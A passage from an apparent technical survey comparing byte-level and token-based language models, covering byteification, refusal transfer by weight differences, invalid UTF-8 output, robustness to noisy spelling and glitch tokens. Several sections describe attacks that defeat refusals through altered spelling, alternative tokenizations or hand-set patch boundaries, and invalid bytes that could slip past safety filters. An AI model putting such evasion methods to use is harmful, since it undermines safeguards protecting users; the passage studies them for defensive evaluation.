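Bao and colleagues tried to stop the model from relying on spaces by penalizing boundaries next to them. This narrowed the accuracy gap between normal and altered text from 19.6 points to 14.5, but accuracy fell on both, from 72.9% to 58.5% on normal text and from 53.3% to 44.1% on altered text. Training the boundary predictor on text without spaces did little harm but barely helped. Models apparently need spaces to divide ordinary text well, even though any user can add or remove them.

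### Copying the old tokenizer

The third view is almost literally true of byteification, because the byte-level model learns to split text where the old tokenizer did. In the first of two stages, Minixhofer and colleagues leave the large transformer unchanged and train the new parts around it on about 43 billion bytes. The training error has a term for each new part.

For the boundary predictor, let *y*(*t*) be 1 if the old tokenizer ends a token at byte *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *p*(*t*) be the predicted probability of a boundary there. The error is

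*L*(boundary) = − Σ [*y*(*t*) log *p*(*t*) + (1 − *y*(*t*)) log(1 − *p*(*t*))]

It is zero only if the predictor is certain and right at every byte.

The encoder must produce patch vectors that can replace the old token embeddings. Minixhofer and colleagues pass both through the first four layers of the large transformer and penalize the distance between the results. This worked much better than comparing the vectors directly, since similar vectors can have different effects in later layers.

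The decoder must give each patch the probability that the old model gave the corresponding token:

*P*(byte 1) × *P*(byte 2) × … × *P*(last byte, with end of patch) = *P*(token)

Suppose the old model gives the token "the" a probability of 0.3. The decoder could match it with 0.6 for the t, 0.625 for the h and 0.8 for an e that ends the patch, because 0.6 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.3. Another loss term trains the decoder to predict the actual next byte.

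In the second stage, they trained the whole model on about 173 billion bytes to predict the next byte, so the large transformer could learn to use information about spelling. They kept the boundary term, so the model still had to follow the old tokenizer's boundaries. For faster versions with longer patches, they removed some of those boundaries from the training target. They also considered using the old tokenizer to divide prompts, but that would have kept the model dependent on an external program.

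Bao and colleagues train the parts one after another. They first match the encoder's vectors to the old embeddings, then train the encoder and main transformer to reproduce the old model's predictions, and then train the boundaries. At this point the model reads bytes but still writes tokens, and a final stage gives it a byte-level output. Training used 125 billion bytes. Scores on MMLU fell from 56.0% to 51.8% for a Llama model and from 73.0% to 68.5% for a Qwen model.

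When Bao and colleagues trained all the parts of an OLMo 2 model together instead of in separate steps, its average score was 7.3 points lower. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the parts together, but their finished conversion of the same model averaged 60.4% on seven tests, compared with 58.1% for Bao and colleagues' finished version. Whether the separate steps are necessary seems to depend on other details of the method.

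Byteification may be the least promising way to avoid the tokenizer's safety problems. With the small vocabulary from the first section, the old tokenizer splits the misspelled *lowre* into [low, r, e, ·]. A predictor that copied the tokenizer perfectly would put patch boundaries in the same places, so the large transformer would receive much the same fragments as before. The second stage could still train the transformer to process fragments better, because each patch vector now carries information about its letters.

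### Whether refusals would carry over

Bolmo started from a version of Olmo 3 that had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. Normally a developer would have to add this training afterwards, but Minixhofer and colleagues found that they could transfer some of it from a token-based model. They took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning, calculated how each weight in its transformer layers differed from the base model, and added the difference to Bolmo:

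new weight = Bolmo weight + (trained Olmo weight − base Olmo weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base Olmo model, 0.56 in the trained one and 0.47 in Bolmo, its new value in Bolmo is 0.53. Without further training, Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the trained Olmo model.

The method can't update Bolmo's encoder and decoder, because Olmo has no corresponding weights. It therefore works only if the trained inner layers remain compatible with the untrained parts around them. Minixhofer and colleagues tested this on a range of token-based models by replacing each trained model's embeddings with its base model's and measuring how well it predicted instruction data. Many lost little, and those trained only with reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, but some became substantially worse. Larger models tended to lose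 less, though the trend was weak.

These experiments don't measure refusals, so we can again only infer whether refusals would transfer. There is some reason for optimism, because in the studies of altered spelling, refusals broke down in the later layers of the transformer, which the transfer updates. But a refusal also depends on the first few words of the answer, and the decoder that produces them would remain as it was before safety training. Developers also usually teach refusals with example answers and preference training, and there is less evidence that the model's parts stay compatible after these kinds of training.

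A developer could test this with little effort before converting anything, by restoring the base embeddings of a safety-trained model and counting how often it still refuses. A small average loss in prediction would not show that the model still refuses, because refusals could disappear without changing the average much.

Even a perfect transfer would carry over the gaps in safety training, because adding weight differences to a model doesn't supply the missing examples.

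Training the byte-level model directly avoids these problems. Bao and colleagues had a partly converted model generate its own answers to 77,000 prompts, then trained it to match the probabilities that an instruction-tuned Llama model assigned at each step. This raised its MMLU score from 52.5% to 54.6%. The same method could presumably train a student model to refuse the requests that a safety-trained teacher refuses. The teacher could receive the normal spelling while the student received an altered one, as in Aswal and Jaiswal's repair.

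### Byte-level output from an unchanged model

Developers can also get byte-level predictions from a token-based model without changing it, to fix the errors that occur when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a small OLMo 2 model the prompt "Hello wor", which the tokenizer cut into [Hello, _wor]. Because the tokenizer never splits "world" that way, the model gave "ld" a probability of only 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gave the whole token "_world" a probability of 0.03, so adding "wor" to the prompt had made "world" a less likely continuation.

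Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, correct this by considering every canonical token sequence that the finished text could have. A sequence "covers" the prompt if it spells the whole prompt and its last token reaches or passes the end. The probability of the prompt is the sum over all of them:

*P*(prompt) = Σ *P*(token sequence), over all canonical sequences that cover the prompt

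The probability of the next byte is then *P*(prompt + byte) / *P*(prompt).

The small vocabulary from the first section gives a simple example. The prompt is "lowe", and two canonical sequences cover it, [low, er·] and [low, e]. Suppose that after "low" the model gives "er·" a probability of 0.3 and "e" a probability of 0.1, and that after [low, e] it gives "r" a probability of 0.2, as in *lowered*. An ordinary model would receive the prompt as [low, e] and predict an r with a probability of 0.2. The corrected probability is

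(0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8

The number of covering sequences could be enormous, but in BPE only the last few tokens of a text are ever uncertain. Hayase and colleagues use this fact to limit the computation. An early exact method would have needed to process about 2 × 10^30 tokens, whereas in their test ordinary BPE needed 23.5 and their method needed an average of 0.72 more. A model that writes text one byte at a time has to do this extra processing for every byte.

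Phan and colleagues' method improved results by 18% on tasks that involve filling in missing code. Byte-level output also makes it possible to combine models with different tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues use this to transfer the effects of instruction training from one model to another while the models run.

With both methods, the model still receives canonical tokens, so a misspelled word in the middle of a prompt still breaks into the same fragments. They also exclude non-canonical sequences, so an attacker who can send only bytes can't choose where the text is split into tokens, but an ordinary text box gives the same protection. A company could truthfully describe such a system as byte-level even though all the weaknesses linked to altered spelling would remain.

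### Output that isn't valid text

Byte-level models can also produce invalid text, whether or not they use patches, because not every sequence of bytes is valid UTF-8. The first byte of a multi-byte character determines how many more must follow, and each of those must be between 128 and 191. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can produce invalid output if its vocabulary contains even one entry that isn't valid text by itself, since the model could write that entry and stop. In a byte-level model, half of the 256 symbols are such entries, because only the bytes from 0 to 127 are complete characters.

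The result applies to both byte-level BPE and tokenizers that fall back on single bytes for rare characters. That includes the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Firestone and colleagues examined. It shows only that invalid output is possible, and finding out how often it happens requires measurement.

A second proof shows that converting two pieces of output to characters separately can give a different result from joining them first. This affects software that displays text while the model is still writing. For example, the logical symbol ∀ consists of the bytes E2, 88 and 80. If a model writes the first two as one token and the third as another, neither token is valid text on its own. A program that converts each token as it arrives will show replacement marks, usually a question mark in a diamond, instead of the symbol. Several widely used programs for running language models,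 including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug. Their developers fixed it by holding back unfinished characters until the remaining bytes arrive. If a model writes one byte at a time, the software must do this for every character outside basic English text.

Software that forces a model to follow a grammar can fail more severely. SynCode, one such tool, checked whole characters and crashed on all 100 examples in a test that asked a model to answer with an emoji. After its developers changed it to check bytes, it no longer crashed, and 62% of the answers were correct.

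Invalid bytes can also create a security problem. Firestone and colleagues cite the Unicode standard's warning that silently deleting them can join the text on either side and change its meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code. By the same reasoning, a safety filter could approve one version of an answer while another program, which handles the invalid bytes differently, displays or runs a different one.

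#### How often it happens

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (355 million parameters) on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese to see when it learned to write valid UTF-8. It had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and spelled characters outside that vocabulary byte by byte. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to finish characters correctly took 4.2 billion. A model can therefore look well trained by the usual measure before it reliably produces valid text.

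The test was deliberately hard. Moon and colleagues gave the model the first bytes of a character, without any other text, and let it continue. They scored the result in two ways. The strict score counts only output that is valid from beginning to end, and the partial score gives credit for unfinished characters:

partial score = (bytes in finished characters + progress × bytes in the last, unfinished one) / all bytes

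When one complete three-byte character is followed by two of another's three bytes, progress is 2/3. The partial score is (3 + 2/3 × 2) / 5, or about 87%, while the strict score is zero.

At the end of training, the partial score was 96% for common characters and 87% for characters the model had never seen. A character's length mattered more than its rarity. Given only the first byte of an unseen four-byte character, the model scored 0%. In all 43 cases, it wrote the bytes of the same emoji, the only four-byte character in its training data.

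Moon and colleagues then tested ten open models the same way, with and without a sentence before the unfinished character. The last column shows how often each model wrote the right character when given the sentence.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Right character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 99.7% | 89.8% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
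| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 28.0% | 14.3% |

These figures don't mean that half of Mistral's ordinary output is invalid, because prompts rarely stop in the middle of a character. The low strict scores may also partly reflect answers that the test cut off before the last character was complete. Moon and colleagues suggest that rare byte sequences could push a model into output that gets past safety filters, but they did not test this.

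All of these models use tokens, so the results don't apply directly to BLT or Bolmo. A byte-level model might do better, because it is trained throughout to write multi-byte characters one byte at a time. The last column gives some support for this. Llama 2 and Mistral, which have small vocabularies and spell out many characters in bytes, found the right character far more often than Qwen 3.5, which has a large vocabulary and rarely spells characters out.

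A developer can also guarantee valid text by blocking any byte that can't come next and not letting the model stop in the middle of a character. For a byte-level model, this means checking only 256 options at each step. The model can still write the wrong character.

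## Whether byte-level models cope better with altered spelling

Switching to bytes would stop attacks that keep the text of a request and change only its token sequence. Whether it would also help against altered spelling has to be tested, and the evidence so far is about accuracy, not refusals.

### When the text stays the same

In a byte-level model, every symbol stands for exactly one byte, so each text has only one possible input sequence. Geh and colleagues' attack, which searches through a text's alternative tokenizations, would therefore have no alternatives to search.

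Patch boundaries are an exception, because a text of *n* bytes can still be divided into patches in 2^(*n*−1) ways. BLT computes its boundaries outside the main model, so anyone who runs it on their own machine could change the entropy threshold or set the boundaries by hand. The large transformer would then receive a harmful word in patches that never appeared in safety training.

Setting patch boundaries by hand would probably disturb the model less than changing tokens does. When a token-based model receives [peng, uin] instead of [p, enguin], it looks up entirely different rows of its embedding table. In BLT, the embeddings of the bytes and of the short sequences ending at them don't depend on the boundaries, and neither do the encoder's vectors for individual bytes. The boundaries determine only which of these vectors the encoder combines into a patch. But Bolmo's accuracy fell sharply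 when 4% of its boundary decisions were wrong, so hand-set boundaries might weaken refusals too.

Like attacks that choose the tokens, attacks that set the boundaries matter little in practice, because someone with that much control over the software can usually remove the safety training altogether. They don't apply to plain byte-level transformers, which have no boundaries to set.

### BLT and five kinds of noise

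Altered spelling is a harder case because it changes the bytes too. Most tests of it follow Pagnoni and colleagues, who altered the text of HellaSwag in five ways. In each HellaSwag question, the model picks the most fitting of four endings to a short passage, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Noise | What it does | Example: *drinking* |
|---|---|---|
| AntSpeak | Puts everything in capitals with spaces between the characters | D R I N K I N G |
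| Drop | Removes 10% of characters at random | drinkng |
| RandomCase | Puts a random half of the characters in capitals | dRInKinG |
| Repeat | Repeats 20% of characters, up to four times | drinnnkiing |
| UpperCase | Puts everything in capitals | DRINKING |

They altered the passage, the endings or both, and averaged the results. The table shows the accuracy of three models, each with eight billion parameters. The first two were trained on the same data, about a trillion tokens of text, while Llama 3.1 was trained on about 16 times as much.

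| | Token-based, same data as BLT | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| AntSpeak | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Drop | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| RandomCase | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Repeat | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| UpperCase | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Reported average with noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

On every kind of noise, BLT did better than the token-based model trained on the same data. Its reported average is the same as Llama 3.1's, but this may be a mistake, because the five BLT results in the table average 65.1%. That figure would also fit the text of the paper, where BLT is ahead of Llama 3.1 and leads the model trained on the same data by 8 points.

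Whether the result is a tie or a narrow lead, it shows that a model with a tokenizer can become this robust if it is trained on enough data, probably because larger collections of text contain more typing errors and odd formats. BLT needed much less data to get there. But nobody has published results for a BLT model trained on as much text as Llama 3.1, so its lead might persist at that scale or mostly disappear. Developers of leading models already train on very large collections, so the comparison at that scale is the one that matters to them.

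Pagnoni and colleagues argue that more data doesn't easily teach a token-based model about spelling. They tested this with CUTE, a set of tasks about the letters and words in a text. BLT scored 54.1%, a token-based model trained on the same data scored 27.5%, and Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data, scored 20.0%. Part of this gap probably has another cause, because Llama 3.1 scored 0% on choosing which of two words is spelled more like a third. Guessing would give about 50%, so it may have failed to answer in the expected format. BLT scored 52.4% on the same task, barely better than guessing. It spelled out words correctly 99.9% of the time, but swapped two letters correctly only 11.5% of the time.

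### H-Net's robustness scores

A model that does well on normal text often does well on noisy text simply because it is a better model. To separate the two, Hwang and colleagues calculate how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives the noise:

robustness = 100 × (accuracy with noise − 25) / (accuracy without noise − 25)

All the models were trained only on clean text. A score of 100 means that the noise did not reduce accuracy, and 0 means that it reduced accuracy to chance. The larger token-based transformer's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 32.3%, a score of 22.2. The two-stage H-Net, trained with the same data and computation, fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, a score of 42.8. At the smaller scale, the transformer scored 20.2 and the H-Net 39.0.

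About four-fifths of the larger H-Net's lead in noisy accuracy came from the two kinds of noise that change only capitalization. With everything in capitals, H-Net scored 61.7% and the token-based model 43.0%. With missing characters, the scores were 34.7% and 30.7%, and with spaces between the characters, H-Net was slightly behind. This is probably because a byte-level model can handle capitals by learning 26 pairs of letters, whereas a tokenizer often splits a word in capitals into quite different pieces from the same word in lowercase. The overall score is less impressive for safety, since the attacks in earlier sections mostly changed the letters of a word and not their case.

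The robustness score can also make a weak model look better than it is. At the smaller scale, a plain byte-level transformer scored 36.9 for robustness and the token-based model scored 20.2, but their accuracy with noise was almost the same (30.7% and 30.9%). The byte-level model was much less accurate on normal text, so its accuracy fell less when noise was added.

Later tests add little certainty. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, gradually lengthened H-Net's patches during training. Their largest model averaged 31.6% with noise, compared with 27.7% for a slightly larger token-based model, but both figures are close to guessing, and the byte-level model was also better on normal text. Their ordinary one-stage H-Net averaged 30.8%, although Hwang and colleagues had reported 38.6% for the same design, size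 and collection of web training text. Accuracy figures from different papers are evidently not comparable, even when the test has the same name. Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, tested five byte-level models with about 100 million parameters, including BLT, but they scored only 29% to 30% even on normal text, too low for noise to make much difference.

### Converting a model to bytes doesn't make it robust

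Bao and colleagues converted token-based models to byte-level ones and tested them with the same five kinds of noise. The table shows the models' robustness scores before conversion and after each of its two stages.

| Model | Token-based original | Reads bytes, writes tokens | Reads and writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.7 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

Reading bytes made neither model more robust overall, and the second stage made both less robust. Bao and colleagues suggest that this stage may make the patch boundaries more fragile. But in the Llama model, the new output parts seem to be the cause. The score had already dropped to 48.5 in an intermediate version, when only those parts had been trained and the boundary predictor was unchanged. Training the whole model then raised it to 55.4.

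When the test puts noise in the endings, a model has to assign a probability to each misspelled ending, so a weakness in the part that produces output can lower its score even if the rest of the model handles the passage well. A chatbot might not have this problem, because it normally answers a misspelled request in standard spelling.

Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of the Llama model on noisy HellaSwag questions. The robustness score rose to 68.7 for the token-based original, 69.9 for the version that reads bytes, and 69.0 for the intermediate version that also writes bytes. Training on noisy text helped much more than switching to bytes, as we would expect if gaps in training were the main problem.

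AntSpeak was the exception. After ten passes through the training data, the token-based model's accuracy was still 46.6%, while the byte-level version had improved from 48.8% to 56.1%. For this alteration at least, the tokenizer seems to limit what a model can learn from examples.

### Programming problems

In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran tests on computer code with models that read prompts in a different form from most of their training data. In training, 90% of the samples were in a compressed form, such as tokens, and 10% were in bytes. Compressed samples are shorter, so a model can learn from more text with the same amount of computation. After training, the model runs on bytes alone.

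They tested models with seven billion parameters on programming problems, changing the function names, layout, syntax or wording of the description while keeping the meaning. Each problem had five altered versions, and a model got credit only if it solved all five.

| Training data | Form of the prompt | Normal problems solved | Altered problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
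| Bytes | Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| 90% tokens, 10% bytes | Bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| 90% neural compression, 10% bytes | Bytes | 30.5% | 19.8% |

The neural compression uses a small language model to turn text into a shorter code. The byte-level model solved more altered problems than the token-based one, even though it was weaker on normal problems. The third model did as well on altered problems as the pure byte-level model, so a model doesn't have to learn mainly from bytes to get this benefit. The differences among the three models that read bytes are too small to rank them.

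Most of the byte-level models' advantage came from changes in layout, such as indentation and blank lines, which barely affected them but badly hurt the model that read tokens. This result is relevant to attacks that insert extra spaces, but much less relevant to misspelled words.

Models of this kind can also read the same text as more than one sequence. The version trained mostly on tokens has both the 256 bytes and 96,640 tokens in its vocabulary, and it can read a prompt in either form. Someone who can send symbol numbers directly could therefore choose to send tokens. The researchers found that ability carried over well from tokens to bytes but poorly from bytes to tokens. If refusals behaved the same way, safety training in bytes alone would leave requests in tokens poorly covered. This is only an inference, and a service could block such requests by accepting only text.

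### A model that reads characters

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that tokenization makes misspellings worse. Across five tokenizer families, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

They then trained four sentence encoders with the same recipe. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT read subword tokens, and CANINE reads single characters. When each character of the test sentences had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, CANINE kept 70% of its normal performance at judging how similar two sentences were, and the other three kept 49% to 55%. When whole words were removed instead, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage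 was specific to spelling.

This is heavy noise, since a 10% chance per character damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). CANINE also differs from the others in its architecture, which could explain part of its lead. When word edits and character edits changed the same number of tokens, the word edits shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much, so the number of changed tokens isn't the only thing that matters.

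Training on misspelled sentences helped here too. Tao and colleagues found that a BERT model kept 59% of its performance with this training and 52% without it, while CANINE kept 70%. They also trained several ordinary language models on noisy text and measured how far misspellings shifted the probabilities for the next token. On a scale from 0 to about 0.69, the average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.17, which is about the same as the shift from missing words.

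### Why accuracy doesn't settle safety

Taken together, these results make it likely that a byte-level model reads altered text somewhat better than a token-based model with the same training. None of the studies measured refusals, though, and better reading could make a model either safer or more dangerous. If a model has to understand a request to give a useful harmful answer, then

harmful answers = share of requests understood × (1 − share of those refused)

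A model that understands more misspelled requests may give more or fewer harmful answers, depending on how its refusal rate changes, which an accuracy test can't measure. As an invented example, suppose a token-based model understands 60% of misspelled harmful requests and refuses 70% of the ones it understands. It gives a harmful answer to 18% of all the requests (0.6 × 0.3). A byte-level model that understands 90% and also refuses 70% of those would give a harmful answer to 27%. It would have to refuse 80% of the requests it understands to match the token-based model. If it refused 95%, the rate of harmful answers would fall to 4.5%.

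Some evidence suggests that a model that gets better at reading altered spelling doesn't always get better at refusing harmful requests written in it. Llama 3.1 was about as accurate as BLT on noisy text, but Li, Liu and Wu used altered spelling to overturn its refusals, among other models'. Aswal and Jaiswal's phonetic spellings were most effective against the models that understood them best.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack because it mostly falls on words unrelated to safety, while an attacker can try many alterations of the few words that matter and keep the one that works. A byte-level model might still be harder to attack this way, since each alteration changes less of its input, unless the attacker finds alterations that also disrupt the patch boundaries.

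### An experiment that would tell

The direct test suggested earlier would give a token-based model and a byte-level model the same safety training. It needs two models that differ only in how they read text. The closest existing pair is Pagnoni and colleagues' BLT and the token-based model from the same experiment, which were trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The models that Bao and colleagues converted share most of their weights with the originals, so comparing them takes less work, but like Bolmo they copy the old tokenizer's boundaries.

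The safety training would use only standard spelling. The researchers would then give each model harmful and harmless requests, in standard and altered spelling, and compare how much the alteration reduces refusals of the harmful ones:

advantage of bytes = drop in refusals (token-based) − drop in refusals (byte-level)

If altered spelling lowered refusals from 95% to 55% in the token-based model and from 95% to 80% in the byte-level one, the byte-level model's advantage would be 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. The harmless requests would show whether a model refuses anything odd-looking. The researchers would also need to rate how useful the harmful answers are. They would need to check separately how well each model understands altered text, for instance by asking it to restore the standard spelling of harmless sentences.

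| Byte-level model's response to altered requests, compared with the token-based model's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refuses more harmful requests but no more harmless ones | It recognises harm better |
| Refuses more of both | It is more suspicious of unusual text |
| Refuses equally often, but gives more useful harmful answers | Better reading helps the attacker |
| Refuses and answers about the same | The form of the input matters little, and the gap in safety training remains |

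The choice of alterations could easily bias the result. Spellings that a search had tuned to break up tokens would make the byte-level model look safer than it is, so the researchers should run a separate search against each model, with the same number of attempts, and also test random noise. They could then add altered requests to the safety training and repeat the test to see whether the byte-level model learns to refuse them from fewer examples and with fewer mistaken refusals.

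A model trained on both tokens and bytes would allow an even closer comparison, because the same weights could process each request in either form. The model would need safety training in both forms. Otherwise, the test would measure how well refusals carry over from one form to the other.

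## Whether under-trained vocabulary entries would disappear

Under-trained tokens seem to be the tokenizer problem that a switch to bytes would most clearly reduce, because a byte-level model has no subword vocabulary to contain them. But a few of the 256 bytes are themselves under-trained, and some byte-level models have other large tables in which the problem could return.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

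Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by chance while sorting the 50,257 token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, a similar open model, into clusters. Most clusters contained words with related meanings. To check what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", although they rarely belonged to the cluster. Many lay close to the average of all the embeddings.

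Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to such requests with evasions, unrelated words, invented spellings and sometimes insults. It also gave different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should always produce the same text.

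To find more, they had the GPT-3 model repeat every token in the vocabulary, then passed the few thousand doubtful cases to ChatGPT. That left 374 tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". Many of the confused ones were pieces of familiar words, and the mistakes were easy to explain. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics".

A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested whether three models could repeat 85 anomalous tokens after seeing a few examples of correct repetition. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 21% of them, compared with 82% of ordinary English words. The largest GPT-2 repeated 51% and 98%, and GPT-J 20% and 100%. In the largest GPT-2, the anomalous tokens were unusually far from the average embedding instead of close to it, so distance from the average was not a dependable way to find them.

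### Why training misses some entries

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often build it on different text. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built GPT-2's vocabulary from raw web pages, including online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, and then trained the models on more carefully selected text. A string could be common enough in the raw pages to get a vocabulary entry but almost absent from the training text.

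Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, the original post, traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Their usernames would have appeared very often in a Reddit dataset, and a filter for low-quality text would have removed nearly all their comments. This is a guess about OpenAI's data, but it fits the strings well.

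BPE also creates rare entries by itself, because it keeps the intermediate results of its merges. In the small vocabulary from the first section, "lo" exists only as a step towards "low". If "lo" appears in the training text only as part of "low", the tokenizer never outputs "lo". GPT-2's " TheNitrome" is an example, left over from building " TheNitromeFan".

A token's input embedding receives a correction only when the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise it keeps the random values it started with, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With a learning rate *η* and a decay rate *λ*, an entry that never occurs has this value after *n* steps:

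value = starting value × (1 − *ηλ*)^*n*

With a learning rate *η* = 0.0003, weight decay *λ* = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of the starting value is left. Whether or not the entry shrinks, it contains no information about the text it stands for, and the later layers receive a vector they were never trained to use.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into an automatic test for open-weight models. It has three steps.

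1. They turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can't produce the original one, and they set it aside as unreachable. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. If the model has separate tables for input and output, they use the length of the input embedding, which tends to be small for a token that training has missed.
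3. They take the most suspicious 2% and write repetitive prompts that would make a normal token a very likely continuation. If the model still gives the candidate a probability below 1%, they count it as confirmed.

Some models use a single table for input and output, and these need a different measure in the second step. At every position in the training text, the model learns to make the correct next token more likely and all the others less likely. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, so all untrained tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be untrained, such as unused placeholders, to get a reference vector *u*. They then calculate

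distance(*i*) = 1 − cos(*E*(*i*), *u*)

where *E*(*i*) is the output embedding of token *i*. A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the untrained ones.

OLMo's training data is public, so the measures could be checked against how often each token actually occurred. They matched closely for both common and rare tokens. Running the third step on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were already in the top 2% as ranked by the measures.

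Their results for four models support the idea that mismatched data is the cause.

| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |

Both models that borrowed a tokenizer had several times as many under-trained tokens as the model it came from. "SolidGoldMagikarp" tested as normal in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J. Across all the models tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. GPT-NeoX's result suggests that a developer can keep using a tokenizer and still get rid of nearly all such tokens by building it from the text the model will train on.

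### Tokens that contain part of a character

Byte-level BPE vocabularies also contain incomplete tokens, which hold only part of a character. Land and Bartolo left these out of their confirmation step because they can't be written into a prompt by themselves. Their embedding measures still show that many are under-trained, often because they are left over from building a longer token.

An incomplete token can cause trouble even when it is common. Many mathematical symbols begin with the bytes E2 and 88, so a tokenizer might merge these two into one token. The byte AD is also common, as the last byte of characters in many scripts. Together the three bytes encode ∭, the triple integral sign, which is rare. Both tokens would therefore appear often in the training data but almost never as a pair, and neither means much on its own. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call such pairs "improbable bigrams"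 and present them as a vulnerability of byte-level tokenizers.

### A much larger count

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report far higher numbers in *GlitchPatch*. They tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models by asking the model to repeat the token's text, spell it out and count its characters. They label a token a glitch if the model fails any one of these tasks. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen 3.8 27B's are glitch tokens.

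Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens (0.43% of the vocabulary) in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary as Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues count 22,026, about forty times as many, but the two studies measure different things.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at repeating | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Fails at repeating or spelling | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Fails at any of the three tasks | 17.2% | 11.9% |

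Counting and spelling are hard for a token-based model even when the token is well trained, because the model has to infer the letters. The repetition test is also stricter than Land and Bartolo's. It requires an exact copy on the first attempt, whereas they classed a token as normal if the model gave it a probability of as little as 1% on any of several prompts. A fragment like "bsite" that the model corrects to "website" would fail the newer test but could easily pass the older one.

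The model's ability also affects the result. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but 28% fewer glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues' figure is therefore best read as the share of entries that a model handles unreliably for any reason, and under-trained tokens are probably a small part of that share.

These failures can affect real tasks. A model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the name had a space before "awesome". Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into questions about a named thing, sentences to copy, and code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. There is no figure for normal tokens on the same tasks, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with the token.

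In ordinary use such tokens don't come up often. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one.

### Repair without changing the model

Tang and colleagues found that deleting the merges that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer produces smaller pieces instead, makes the problem worse overall. It fixed 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of their normal tokens, which are far more numerous. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can build "Infrastructure", which works normally.

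GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer. When a known glitch token appears in the finished sequence, GlitchPatch replaces it with several normal tokens that spell the same text. This deliberately uses non-canonical tokenization, which most models can process reasonably well. "Infrastructure" keeps its usual token because the glitch token never appears in the word's final sequence.

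The replacement for each token comes from a search that runs once, in advance. It lists the ways to spell the token with normal vocabulary entries, ranks them by a quick estimate, and tries up to eight on 12 test prompts. The score for a replacement is

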